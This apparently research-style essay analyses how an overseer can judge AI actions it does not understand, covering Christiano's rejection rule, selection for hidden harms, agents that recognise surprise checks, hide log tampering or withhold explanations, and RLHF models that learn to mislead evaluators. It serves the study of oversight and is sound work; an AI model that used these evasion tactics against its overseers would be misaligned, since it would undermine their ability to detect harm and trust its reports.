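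This distinction helps to show which unknown consequences an overseer can reasonably ignore. If the engineer thought of the block herself, then the router, the new customer and a thousand other things she hasn't considered are mostly a case of simple cluelessness. They might go badly if she blocks the addresses, and they might go badly if she doesn't. Point 3 of Christiano's objection is true of her and gives her no reason to stop working. (Equal expectations don't remove the risk of a bad surprise, and she should care about that if she couldn't undo the damage.)

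But if a search proposed the block, the symmetry may no longer hold. If the search was sensitive to the action's hidden effects, its selection of this action out of thousands is evidence about those effects. An overseer who knew that the agent favoured harmful effects would have a clear reason to expect harm. If the overseer only suspects this, its situation is closer to complex cluelessness. It has reason to take the agent's choice as a good sign, because the agent is capable and knows a lot, but also as a bad sign, because the agent may know how to fool the overseer.

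### Choosing actions for their hidden effects

A small calculation shows roughly how much the selection matters. Suppose every action the overseer finds acceptable also has a hidden effect, good or bad. Across these actions, the hidden effects follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two thirds lie between −1 and 1, and serious harms are rare. Suppose also that each action has the same visible benefit of 2, so they all look equally good.

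If the agent ignores the hidden effects when it chooses, the expected hidden effect is 0 no matter how many actions it compares, and the overseer gets the 2 it expected. If the agent picks the action with the most harmful hidden effect, the overseer gets the expected minimum of all the draws, which falls as the number of draws rises.

| Acceptable-looking actions compared | Expected hidden effect if the agent ignores it | Expected hidden effect if the agent picks the most harmful | Expected total in the harmful case |
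|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0 | −2.51 | −0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −3.24 | −1.24 |

The actions are the same in both cases, and so is everything the overseer can see about them. With 100 to choose from, the harmful agent typically finds an action so bad that one picked at random would be at least as bad only about 6 times in 1,000. An overseer relying on past experience with randomly chosen actions would expect to almost never see an action that bad.

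Some of this can occur even if the agent doesn't aim at harm. Suppose it ranks the actions by something correlated with harm, such as speed (a network that keeps fewer logs runs a little faster). In this model, the expected hidden effect is the figure from the table multiplied by the correlation. If the correlation is 0.3 and the agent compares 1,000 actions, it is about −0.97, which cancels nearly half of the visible benefit.

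The bell curve is an optimistic assumption because its extremes are mild. Going from 1,000 actions to a million only moves the worst case from −3.24 to about −4.9. Real hidden harms may be concentrated in fewer actions. Suppose instead that one acceptable-looking action in 1,000 would silently destroy the backups, and the others have no hidden effect. An agent that chooses at random would destroy the backups 0.1 per cent of the time, but an agent that searches 1,000 such actions for one that does so would find one about 63 per cent of the time.

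All of these figures depend on how many harmful actions get past the overseer. Rejecting strange proposals helps by leaving the agent fewer actions to choose from. But in the table, cutting the acceptable-looking actions from 1,000 to 100 improves the expected hidden effect only from −3.24 to −2.51. The improvement would be larger if the rule removed harmful actions at a higher rate than harmless ones, which it may well do for harms that need odd preparations but won't for harms that look like routine maintenance.

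### Errors without any harmful intent

Even when the agent has no interest in hidden effects, the action it selects tends to turn out worse than its rating. Suppose the true value of each action follows a standard normal distribution, and the overseer's rating is the true value plus an independent error of the same typical size. The agent proposes the action with the highest rating out of 100.

The ratings vary more than the true values do. Their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, so the highest-rated of 100 actions has an expected rating of 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the variation, so only half of that rating, about 1.77, is expected to be true value, and the rest is error. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it requires no deception. An action gets the top rating partly because it is good and partly because the overseer happened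 to overrate it.

An action worth 1.77 is still much better than one picked at random, which is worth 0 on average. The mistake matters when the overseer compares the top-rated action with an option it knows well. If the network's present configuration is reliably worth 2, an overseer who believes the rating of 3.55 will switch and, on average, be worse off.

A careful overseer can correct for the curse, and the correction turns out to be a graded version of the rejection rule. In this model, if the overseer's error has standard deviation σ, its best estimate of an action's true value is

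estimate = rating / (1 + σ²)

With σ = 1, the overseer should halve the rating, which gives the 1.77 above. Now suppose it understands some actions better than others. A familiar action with a rating of 3 and σ = 0.5 has an estimated value of 3 / 1.25 = 2.4. A baffling one with a rating of 6 and σ = 3 has an estimated value of 6 / 10 = 0.6. The overseer should prefer the familiar action, even though it rated the baffling one twice as high. It can therefore mark down an action that is hard to understand, and it doesn't need to divide actions into two classes or list every consequence to do so. I think this fully answers the charge of incoherence.

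The overseer still has to know how large its errors are. Another commenter under Christiano's post sketched a way to estimate this when the overseer's judgements come from a model trained on examples labelled by people. The scheme splits the examples into 30 parts, trains a separate model on every combination of 10 parts, and rejects an action if any model classifies it as unacceptable. Even if 20 examples are mislabelled, at least one model is trained only on correctly labelled ones. The scheme would require about 30 million models, and the commenter offered it only as an illustration. It gives "I don't understand this action" a usable meaning, which is that several plausible readings of the evidence lead to different judgements about the action. But if none of the labellers recognised a certain kind of harm, all the models may classify it as acceptable.

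The correction also fails in the harmful case, where the agent chooses an action because of something the overseer can't see. For example, an overseer that is confident about a piece of routine maintenance will use a small σ and barely reduce the rating, whatever the agent knows about the maintenance. The correction still holds in the innocent case, where the agent picks the action with the highest rating, because the overseer can see the rating and allow for it.

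### An agent that searches for harmful plans

In the most extreme harmful case, an agent searches all possible plans for a malicious one that looks normal. The commenter expected training to remove the malicious aim gradually, by favouring similar agents that care slightly more about looking good.

In an invented example, an honest plan scores 9 for approval and 0 by the malicious standard, while a harmful plan scores 8.5 and 10. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total of the approval score plus *m* times the malicious score. It therefore chooses the harmful plan if 8.5 + 10*m* is more than 9, which happens when *m* is above 0.05. Training rewards only approval, so an agent with *m* = 0.1 chooses the harmful plan and earns 8.5, while an agent with *m* = 0.04 chooses the honest plan and earns 9. Training favours the second agent, as the commenter predicted.

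Once *m* falls below 0.05, though, training in this situation no longer reduces it, because an agent with *m* = 0.04 chooses the same plan and earns the same reward as an agent with no malicious aim. If the agent later meets a harmful plan with an approval score of 8.9, it values that plan at 9.3 and the alternative at 9, so it chooses the harmful one. Training on a wide range of situations would lower the threshold, but only as far as those situations test for smaller values of *m*.

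Tied scores are a worse problem. Suppose the overseer scores plans out of ten and gives 100 plans the top score. An agent that picks one of these at random earns the same reward as an agent that picks the most harmful. The expected hidden effect is 0 for the first agent and −2.51 for the second, by the figures above.

The participant who had imagined this agent replied that the commenter's argument works in theory, but that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this in practice, because it doesn't always find the best possible agent. It may settle on one that every small change makes worse. The participant was particularly worried about inner optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal different from the one used in training. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* describes a similar failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in which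 part of the reward function would have penalised the AI in a certain situation, but the situation comes up only later, when the penalty is too late to help.

In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, training removed the camera-blocking habit, but blocking the camera lowered the agent's approval. The experiment supports the commenter in cases where harm lowers the score, but it is not evidence about harm that leaves the score unchanged.

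The participant compared the harmful agent to lobbyists and to spies in films, who also make harmful plans look respectable. The commenter objected that a lobbyist knows more than the politician and has more time for the issue, whereas under iterated amplification the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The participant agreed that the comparison was imperfect and claimed only to be unsure what would happen, worrying mostly because there was no argument that things would go well. That seems a fair summary of the disagreement, since neither had shown how often a harmful plan would get past an overseer with those advantages.

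The search may also take place outside the agent. A commenter elsewhere under the post imagined an agent whose thoughts about an unrelated topic happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Training produced an agent that thinks this way because doing so earned a high reward. The agent isn't planning an attack, so an overseer who read its reasons would find nothing wrong. This is a problem for the reading of the rule that only requires the overseer to know why the agent chose its action. Another participant expected training to change the agent slowly enough for an overseer to catch such a development early. The commenter doubted that future training methods would have to work slowly, since people sometimes see where a series of improvements is heading and skip to the end.

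The commenter who proposed the rejection rule meant it to handle inner optimisers only in combination with methods for preventing the worst failures. One such method is adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the agent behave unacceptably and then train it not to. The other participant pointed out that these methods also depend on an overseer who can work out what the agent knows about how good its action is. Developers may find an input on which the agent tampers with the logs, but they will train the tampering away only if someone looking at the result can recognise it.

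## The cost of rejecting actions that are good for unknown reasons

An overseer who can't see the merit of a brilliant new defence will mark it down just as they would log tampering, so the rejection rule rules out useful actions even if the agent never causes trouble. Christiano gives the example of an action X that works in practice, although it is quite hard to discover why. He thought it plausible that regularities of this kind matter a great deal to how people behave intelligently.

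It can take a long time to learn why something works. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on twelve sailors with scurvy, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its ships in 1795, but chemists didn't identify vitamin C until around 1930. If the navy had refused to use lemon juice until somebody could explain why it worked, its sailors would have gone without it for about another 135 years.

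How much the overseer loses by following the rule depends on what else it can approve. If it understands another action nearly as good as X, it loses almost nothing by rejecting X. Christiano was worried about cases where X is much better than any action the overseer understands, and where that gap stays large as the overseer improves.

### Why a stronger overseer may not recover the loss

The commenter had accepted the loss because amplification could make it up later, but Christiano doubted that it would. If the reasoning behind X is complicated, the overseer may be unable to follow it until the agent is much more capable. By the time the overseer can approve X, the agent will have found a better action, Y, which works for reasons that only a still more sophisticated agent could understand.

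An agent can learn that an action works without anyone learning why. Training repeatedly adjusts the agent, keeping whatever leads to better actions, and the agent picks up regularities that nobody wrote down. The overseer can study the same data, but it has to turn them into an explicit judgement, and Christiano saw no guarantee that the overseer's procedure would capture everything the agent had learned.

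The argument depends on how much more capability it takes to explain an action than to find it, as a toy model shows. Suppose the agent's capability doubles in each cycle of amplification, so in cycle *n* it can find actions of difficulty 2ⁿ. In one version, the overseer can explain an action only with the help of agents four times as capable as the one that found it. In a harsher version, explaining an action of difficulty *d* takes agents of capability *d*².

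| Difficulty of the action | Cycle in which the agent finds it | Cycle in which the overseer can explain it, if that takes 4*d* | Cycle in which the overseer can explain it, if that takes *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 256 | 8 | 10 | 16 |

With the fourfold requirement, the overseer is always two cycles behind. A developer with no rivals could accept that delay, but one whose rivals don't follow the rule will always be two cycles behind them. With the squared requirement, the delay keeps growing. An amplified overseer has many copies of the agent to work with, and if that makes explaining an action no harder than finding it, the model predicts no delay. The commenter was hoping for something like this.

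Nobody knows which version is closest to the truth, but there are reasons to fear the harsher one. Wei Dai considered a similar problem in a comment on Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). (HCH is an idealised form of iterated amplification, in which a person answers questions with the help of many copies of the same arrangement.) He suspected that the overseer would have to reverse-engineer the AI system, and that the work this takes could easily grow faster than linearly with the size of the computation, perhaps faster than any polynomial. The overseer might have to disentangle opaque algorithms and develop new theory to explain why they work.

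Another commenter there suggested a version of the rejection rule with a budget. If a computation takes *N* steps, the overseer gets *kN* steps to understand it, for some fixed *k*, and treats the computation as problematic if that isn't enough. This limits the computation needed for oversight, but it also rules out any action that takes more than *kN* steps to understand. The commenter did not think Christiano was arguing for this weaker version.

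### Accepting what has worked before

The obvious remedy is to let the overseer approve X on the grounds that it works. The navy accepted lemon juice on that basis, and the commenter meant the rule to allow this. In a later discussion, Christiano said that even his ideal overseer may rely on an intuition "because it works". The overseer must do more only when the intuition also carries information about the world that the historical record can't confirm.

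The later history of lemon juice shows how a good record can mislead people who don't know the reason for it. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. For years nothing seemed to go wrong, because steamships had shortened most voyages and sailors got fresh food again before scurvy could set in. These voyages were hardly a test of the juice. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London compared the two juices in animal experiments and found that lime juice protected much less well. The navy had had decades of apparent success when it made the switch, but without knowing about vitamin C it couldn't tell that the change of fruit mattered.

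Zhu's post is about a more impressive record, that of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. He produced nearly 3,900 results in his short life, many of them through flashes of insight that he credited to his family goddess. His friend P. C. Mahalanobis once gave him a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1 to *n*. The task is to find a house *x* where the house numbers below *x* add up to the same total as those above it.

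The answer is *n* = 288 and *x* = 204, and checking it takes a minute. The numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers from 205 to 288. But Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that covered every street for which the puzzle has a solution. The continued fraction for √2 will do this. Cutting it off at the right point gives 577/408, where 577 is 2 × 288 + 1 and 408 is 2 × 204, and other cut-off points give the other streets. When Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, the answer came to mind.

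Zhu thought that explicit, step-by-step reasoning could verify results like these, and mathematicians have now proved nearly all of Ramanujan's claims. But he saw no reason to expect that such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind them. Universality would require an overseer to know everything the AI knows, and Zhu therefore doubted that it could be achieved for an AI theorem-prover that worked as Ramanujan did.

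Christiano used the same example to show when a track record is not enough. Suppose Ramanujan has intuitions about why certain theorems are true, and other mathematicians come to trust his intuitions by checking them against proofs. If the intuitions also suggest many facts that nobody can check, the mathematicians have to decide whether his track record is reason to trust those too.

### What a thousand checked successes show

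A process might be reliable everywhere, or only where the overseer can check. The overseer would find no mistakes in either case, so the record doesn't show which is true.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, makes this exact. The odds between two hypotheses after some evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

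new odds = old odds × P(record, if reliable everywhere) / P(record, if reliable only where checked)

Suppose the overseer starts out thinking it three times as likely that the process is reliable everywhere as that it is reliable on checked actions but not everywhere. Each checked success has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so it multiplies the odds by 1, and they are still 3 to 1 after a thousand successes or a million.

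The thousand successes give the overseer good reason to feel more confident in the process, but they also make it more probable that the process is reliable only where checked. Suppose the overseer also considers a third possibility, that the process is careless and gets one case in a hundred wrong, whether or not the case is checked. It begins with 60 per cent on "reliable everywhere", 20 per cent on "reliable only where checked" and 20 per cent on "careless". A careless process would pass a thousand checks without a mistake only about 4 times in 100,000, so the probability of "careless" falls almost to zero. The other two possibilities stay in the same ratio, so "reliable everywhere" rises to 75 per cent and "reliable only where checked" to 25 per cent.

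The argument therefore depends heavily on the prior odds. Christiano thought the overseer can extend its trust to cases it can't check, as long as it started out thinking "reliable everywhere" was the more probable hypothesis. This is often sensible. Someone who has checked a calculator on small sums will trust it on large ones, because a calculator is unlikely to work only on sums people can do in their heads. It is less obviously sensible to extend trust this way to a trained agent, because its training rewarded it only where the overseer could judge its work.

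### Surprise checks

To update its odds on the two hypotheses, the overseer needs evidence that they predict differently. It could find a way to check cases that it previously couldn't. For example, it might pay an outside team to spend a month investigating one day of the agent's work, chosen at random after the agent has finished. It might also wait, since a claim that nobody can test this year may be easy to test in five years.

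Suppose a process that is reliable only where checked gets a share *f* of the other cases wrong. If the overseer makes *k* surprise checks and finds no mistakes, the odds become

3 / (1 − *f*)ᵏ to 1

| Share of unchecked cases it would get wrong | Odds after 20 clean surprise checks | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 to 1 | 113,000 to 1 | over 10⁴⁶ to 1 |
| 1% | 3.7 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 | 69,500 to 1 |
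| 0.1% | 3.1 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 |

A hundred surprise checks can provide evidence that a million ordinary checks can't, provided mistakes are reasonably common. If mistakes are rare, even a thousand surprise checks leave a lot of doubt.

The checks also have to surprise the agent. Suppose the agent would misbehave in 10 per cent of unchecked cases but recognises 90 per cent of the surprise checks and behaves well in those. The overseer then finds misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of its checks. A hundred checks that find none bring the odds to 8.2 to 1, compared with 113,000 to 1 if the agent recognised none of the checks. If the agent recognises every check, the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many the overseer makes. Choosing which cases to check after the agent has acted helps, because the agent can't look up the selection beforehand. But it may still be able to tell which cases nobody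 could investigate, and misbehave only in those.

Ramanujan does well by this standard. He left many claims without proofs when he died in 1920, and other mathematicians have spent the century since proving them. He could hardly have known which ones they would manage to prove, so their proofs serve as many surprise checks on his work. An overseer will rarely have a record like that for a new AI system.

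### Whether the remaining doubt is dangerous

A participant in the discussion with Christiano thought the record left far too much doubt. If "reliable everywhere" only has to be the more probable hypothesis, the probability of "reliable only where checked" could be almost 50 per cent. That seemed unsafe to the participant, especially in a scheme that relies on such judgements many times, and they asked whether the overseer should reduce that probability to something negligible. Repetition makes the problem much worse. If an overseer relies on ten processes, each with an independent 75 per cent chance of being reliable everywhere, the chance that all ten are is under 6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it is only about 90 per cent.

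Christiano asked where the 50 per cent came from. He also argued that a process that is right only in the cases he checks is probably not catastrophic. It becomes catastrophic only if it is optimising to push the whole system off course, for example by giving true answers to earn the overseer's trust and exploiting that trust later.

He has a point, because a process can be reliable only where the overseer checks it for many innocent reasons. For example, it may have learned a shortcut that works only on the sort of case the overseer can test. Its mistakes elsewhere aren't aimed at anything, so many of them will be harmless or cancel out, whereas a process that selects actions for their hidden effects can find the rare one that does serious damage. If the overseer's 25 per cent consists of 24 per cent for innocent shortcuts and 1 per cent for a process working against it, only the 1 per cent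 carries a risk of the kind of catastrophe Christiano had in mind.

The reply still leaves two difficulties. An innocent mistake can do terrible damage when the stakes are high, as on a long voyage with only weak lime juice to prevent scurvy. And ordinary checks can't reduce the 1 per cent, since a process optimising for the overseer's trust will try to pass them. Christiano recognised this second difficulty. In his account, the overseer has to know about the optimisation inside the process, because the outputs don't reveal it. A tool that revealed this optimisation would avoid the need for surprise checks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists a way to determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons" as an optional part of its research programme.

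### When an unexplained action is worth the risk

How much doubt the overseer can tolerate depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be the probability that an action is as good as it looks. If it is, the overseer gains *g*, and if it isn't, the overseer loses *H*, both measured against the best action it does understand. On average, accepting the action pays when

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*H*

or, written as odds, when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *H*/*g*.

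Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse proposes to shelve the goods in an order that nobody understands. Its earlier suggestions have all worked, and the odds that this one is good are 3 to 1, so *p* is 0.75. If it works, it will save £2,000 over the next month. If it doesn't, the staff will lose £500 worth of time before they put everything back. Approval is worthwhile at any odds better than 1 to 4, so an overseer who applies the rejection rule here gives up an expected gain of 0.75 × £2,000 − 0.25 × £500 = £1,375.

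Now suppose an agent proposes new rules for releasing water from a dam. They would produce extra electricity worth £2 million, but if they are faulty the dam may fail above a town, a loss the overseer puts at £1 billion. The overseer therefore needs odds of at least 500 to 1 that the rules are sound before approving them. At odds of 3 to 1, the expected result is 0.75 × £2 million − 0.25 × £1 billion, a loss of £248.5 million, so the overseer should reject the rules even though they are probably fine.

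Estimating *p* from the agent's past successes would be a serious mistake. Laplace's formula estimates the chance of another success, after *n* successes in a row, as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a thousand successes this gives 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9 per cent. With that figure, the new rules for the dam have an expected gain of £1 million, and the overseer would approve them.

Laplace's formula assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones in every way that matters. This is false if the agent treats checked and unchecked cases differently or selects actions for their hidden effects. The count of successes may also be wrong if the agent can influence what the overseer sees. These problems reverse the decision at the dam but don't change it in the warehouse, where both 75 and 99.9 per cent are well above what the overseer needs.

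Surprise checks could in principle raise the odds from 3 to 1 to the 500 to 1 needed for the dam. This would take 49 clean checks if a bad process would go wrong in 10 per cent of unchecked cases, and about 5,100 if it would go wrong in 0.1 per cent. But the overseer can't run these checks on a real dam, because a single failure would be the disaster it wants to avoid. It would have to use simulated floods, which the agent might recognise as simulations.

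The formula gives a reason to apply the rejection rule selectively. Where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, the overseer can accept actions on their track record. Elsewhere, it should accept only actions whose merit it can see for itself. The overseer still needs some understanding, because it has to know which kind of case it is in. For example, it can approve the strange shelving without knowing why it saves time, but it needs to know that the new shelves don't block the fire exit.

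### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers some evidence on how much opaque knowledge people can eventually understand. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human chess knowledge, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used but people didn't, and to teach them to top players.

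One of their positions illustrates action X. Most players would capture with the rook on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side, which Schut and colleagues describe as the only plan that keeps its advantage. An overseer who saw no merit in the queen move and insisted on the capture would lose the advantage without knowing it had existed.

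The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, something useful with everything irrelevant removed. To find one, they looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it considered worse. Many directions do this, so they took the one whose numbers have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most of them zero. They then discarded concepts that contained nothing new compared with human games, and concepts they could not teach to another AI system that had no prior knowledge of them. They made chess puzzles from the remaining concepts.

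Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, first tried the puzzles unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in other positions that used the same concepts. Afterwards, all four found AlphaZero's move more often, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. So at least some actions that look wrong to experts are good for reasons that experts can learn.

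The result gives some support to the commenter's hope that overseers will catch up, but it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's advantage people can learn. The filter for teachable concepts removed those that would have been hardest to explain, and the participants were four of the best players in the world, whose level of skill an overseer can't count on having. The timing also fits Christiano's worry. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017, the grandmaster study came out six years later, and people kept building strong chess engines in the meantime.

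Chess also suits an overseer who prefers to judge moves by their results. The rules determine who has won, and at worst a bad move loses a game. So *H* in the formula is tiny, and players can reasonably copy a machine's moves long before they understand them.

### Code review when there is too much to read

Software companies have to decide every day whether to accept work that nobody has fully understood, usually because nobody has had time to study it. A developer proposes a change to a shared program by submitting a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before the change is accepted. When AI tools write the changes, the number of pull requests can grow much faster than the number of people who can read them.

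*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept growing with use. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI.

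The reviewers didn't start rejecting changes they had no time to understand. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and within months automated review covered more changes than human review did. People who still reviewed changes increasingly approved them without comment. The rate at which developers later reversed or repaired changes stayed flat.

As a rough estimate from these figures, a strict rule requiring a human to read every change would have delayed about half of the pull requests, and with them most of the gain in output, if reviewers had kept to their old workload. This is probably too high, since reviewers may have had time to spare and may have become faster. The company was also unusually favourable to AI tools, with no limits on their use, and He and colleagues warn that merged pull requests are only a proxy for productivity. Still, a company with a target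 to meet would have a clear incentive to read less carefully.

The flat repair rate is fairly strong evidence against widespread careless mistakes. But developers reverse a change when somebody notices that it has caused trouble, so the rate is weak evidence about harm that nobody has noticed.

AI developers' own code shows a similar, weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations and counted how many pull requests had at least one formal review by a person other than the author. The share held at roughly 80 per cent for pull requests with no trace of AI and was typically lower for those with traces of AI, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very productive people. But among contributors whom the paper calls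 fleet operators, the share fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79 per cent had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13 and 23 per cent had let AI produce review comments on its own. Its interviews suggest that developers may be turning to these tools because the number of pull requests is growing. A developer who approves a change because an AI tool has explained it may understand the change well, but only if the explanation is right.

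### Proofs that a machine can check

In one setting, formal mathematics, an overseer can safely accept a result without understanding it at all. A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical statement and a proposed proof, both written in a formal language, and checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof's validity doesn't depend on why anyone chose the steps, so a valid proof is just as good if it came from a lucky guess, a dream or an agent that wishes the overseer harm.

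In 1996, mathematicians accepted a result whose proof they found very hard to follow. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Several good mathematicians tried and failed to answer him. A program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof after searching for about eight days, and other software checked its steps. Some people later worked on versions that a human reader could understand, but by then they already knew that the answer was yes.

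Proof checking avoids the trouble with track records because the overseer checks every result, so it doesn't have to extend its trust from checked cases to unchecked ones. A dishonest prover can get exactly the same theorems past the checker as an honest one, and all of them are true. The overseer still has to trust the checker, but that can be a fairly short program that experts have examined for years. Ramanujan's rivals could not have used this method on most of his claims, since he rarely supplied a proof.

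However, the checker guarantees only the statement it was given, so that statement has to include everything the overseer wants. Suppose the overseer asks for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. An agent can supply a program that always returns an empty list, with a valid proof that it meets the specification. The overseer also needed to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. That would fully specify the output, but it would still allow a program that takes a thousand years to finish or deletes the user's files while running.

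Robbins's question was easy to state precisely, because three equations and a definition covered everything mathematicians wanted to know. For the dam, an engineer could ask for a proof that the water never rises above a certain level. The proof would be about equations that describe the river, so it would not cover a crack in the dam that the equations leave out. For a goal such as keeping a company's network safe, nobody can write the statement to be proved, because the overseer would have to list every harm it wants to avoid, including the ones it has never thought of.

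## Whether an explanation from the agent can close the gap

When a formal proof isn't feasible, the agent can still submit an explanation in ordinary language with its action. The commenter proposed this as a fallback, in which the overseer uses the explanation as a hint.

A hint can let the overseer approve a good action that the rejection rule would otherwise block, and the overseer doesn't have to trust whoever gave it. For example, anyone who hears the answer to the puzzle about the street of houses can check it, even though few people could solve the puzzle themselves.

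Christiano saw two problems with the proposal. First, the overseer sometimes needs hints about why an action is bad, and an agent optimizing for a high score has no incentive to give them. The agent that searches for harmful plans would attach a normal explanation to each one. Second, agents can learn complicated regularities from their training data that a hint can't convey. For example, an agent trained on ten million network connections may block one because its timing and size resemble those of past attacks, in a combination that nobody has a name for. "It looks like an attack" would be an honest explanation, but the overseer would learn almost nothing from it.

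### Why an agent might withhold its reasons

Christiano has considered paying the agent to explain itself. Its reward would then be

reward = *R(a)* + *w* × *I(e, a)*

Here *R(a)* is the overseer's score for the action, *I(e, a)* measures how much the overseer learns about the action from the explanation *e*, and *w* is the weight given to that information. William Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that when a good explanation would lower the action's score, the agent can withhold the explanation or switch to an action that is easy to explain but not necessarily good.

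Invented figures for the network agent show both failures. Suppose the overseer mistakes the log tampering for routine maintenance unless the agent explains it.

| Proposal | Overseer's score | Informativeness | Reward if *w* = 0.1 | Reward if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good defence, hard to explain | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre defence, fully explained | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Log tampering, unexplained | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
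| Log tampering, fully explained | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The agent tampers with the logs and keeps quiet about it if *w* is below 0.4, and chooses the mediocre defence if *w* is above 0.4. It does not choose the good defence at any value of *w*.

Saunders proposes that the overseer should remember what it learns. It scores each action before reading that action's explanation, but uses what it learned from all earlier explanations, and it rewards only new information. With *w* = 0.5, the agent now gets 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 the first time it proposes tampering and explains it, more than it could get any other way. The overseer can read the explanation before anything runs, so it can give this reward and still block the action. The second time, the overseer recognises the trick and gives it 0.1, with nothing for the explanation. Once the explanation of the mediocre defence is no longer new either,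 that action gets 0.5, and the good defence, at 0.7 or a little more, becomes the best choice. The agent has no reason to save a trick for later, because training treats each action as a separate episode.

The scheme works only if an explanation of one deceptive action helps the overseer recognise others like it. Otherwise the agent can admit to tampering with one log file and then tamper with another. Saunders also notes that an agent may be able to carry out a deception before it can explain it well, and until it can, the overseer has no way to detect the problem. Training would also be difficult, because each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once.

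### What training for approval does to explanations

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured what happens when a model learns to win approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models on people's judgements. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and in the other it wrote a program.

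The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could run the program and write their own tests. The training reward imitated such judgements. For the answers, it came from models trained on human ratings. For the programs, it depended on passing the two simplest available tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

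| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it argued for a wrong answer. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't being lazier. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the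 problem.

These evaluators could have followed the rejection rule and still accepted many of the wrong outputs, because they believed they could see the outputs' merit. A stricter rule might have helped with the programs, because Wen and colleagues counted any confidence above 50 per cent as approval, and the trained model mostly raised people's confidence in wrong programs to 75 per cent, not 100. But with the questions, people more often accepted wrong answers with complete confidence.

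The models were small even for 2024 and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a patient overseer of a current system would do. The result is still worrying because nobody told the models to mislead anyone or designed a reward to encourage it.

### Training for solutions people can check

An overseer could instead train the agent to write explanations whose mistakes are easy to notice. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school maths problems. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

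A model trained only to get the right answers became much better at this, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution when its role is "helpful", and with an incorrect one when its role is "sneaky". After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and the prover has to convince this new verifier.

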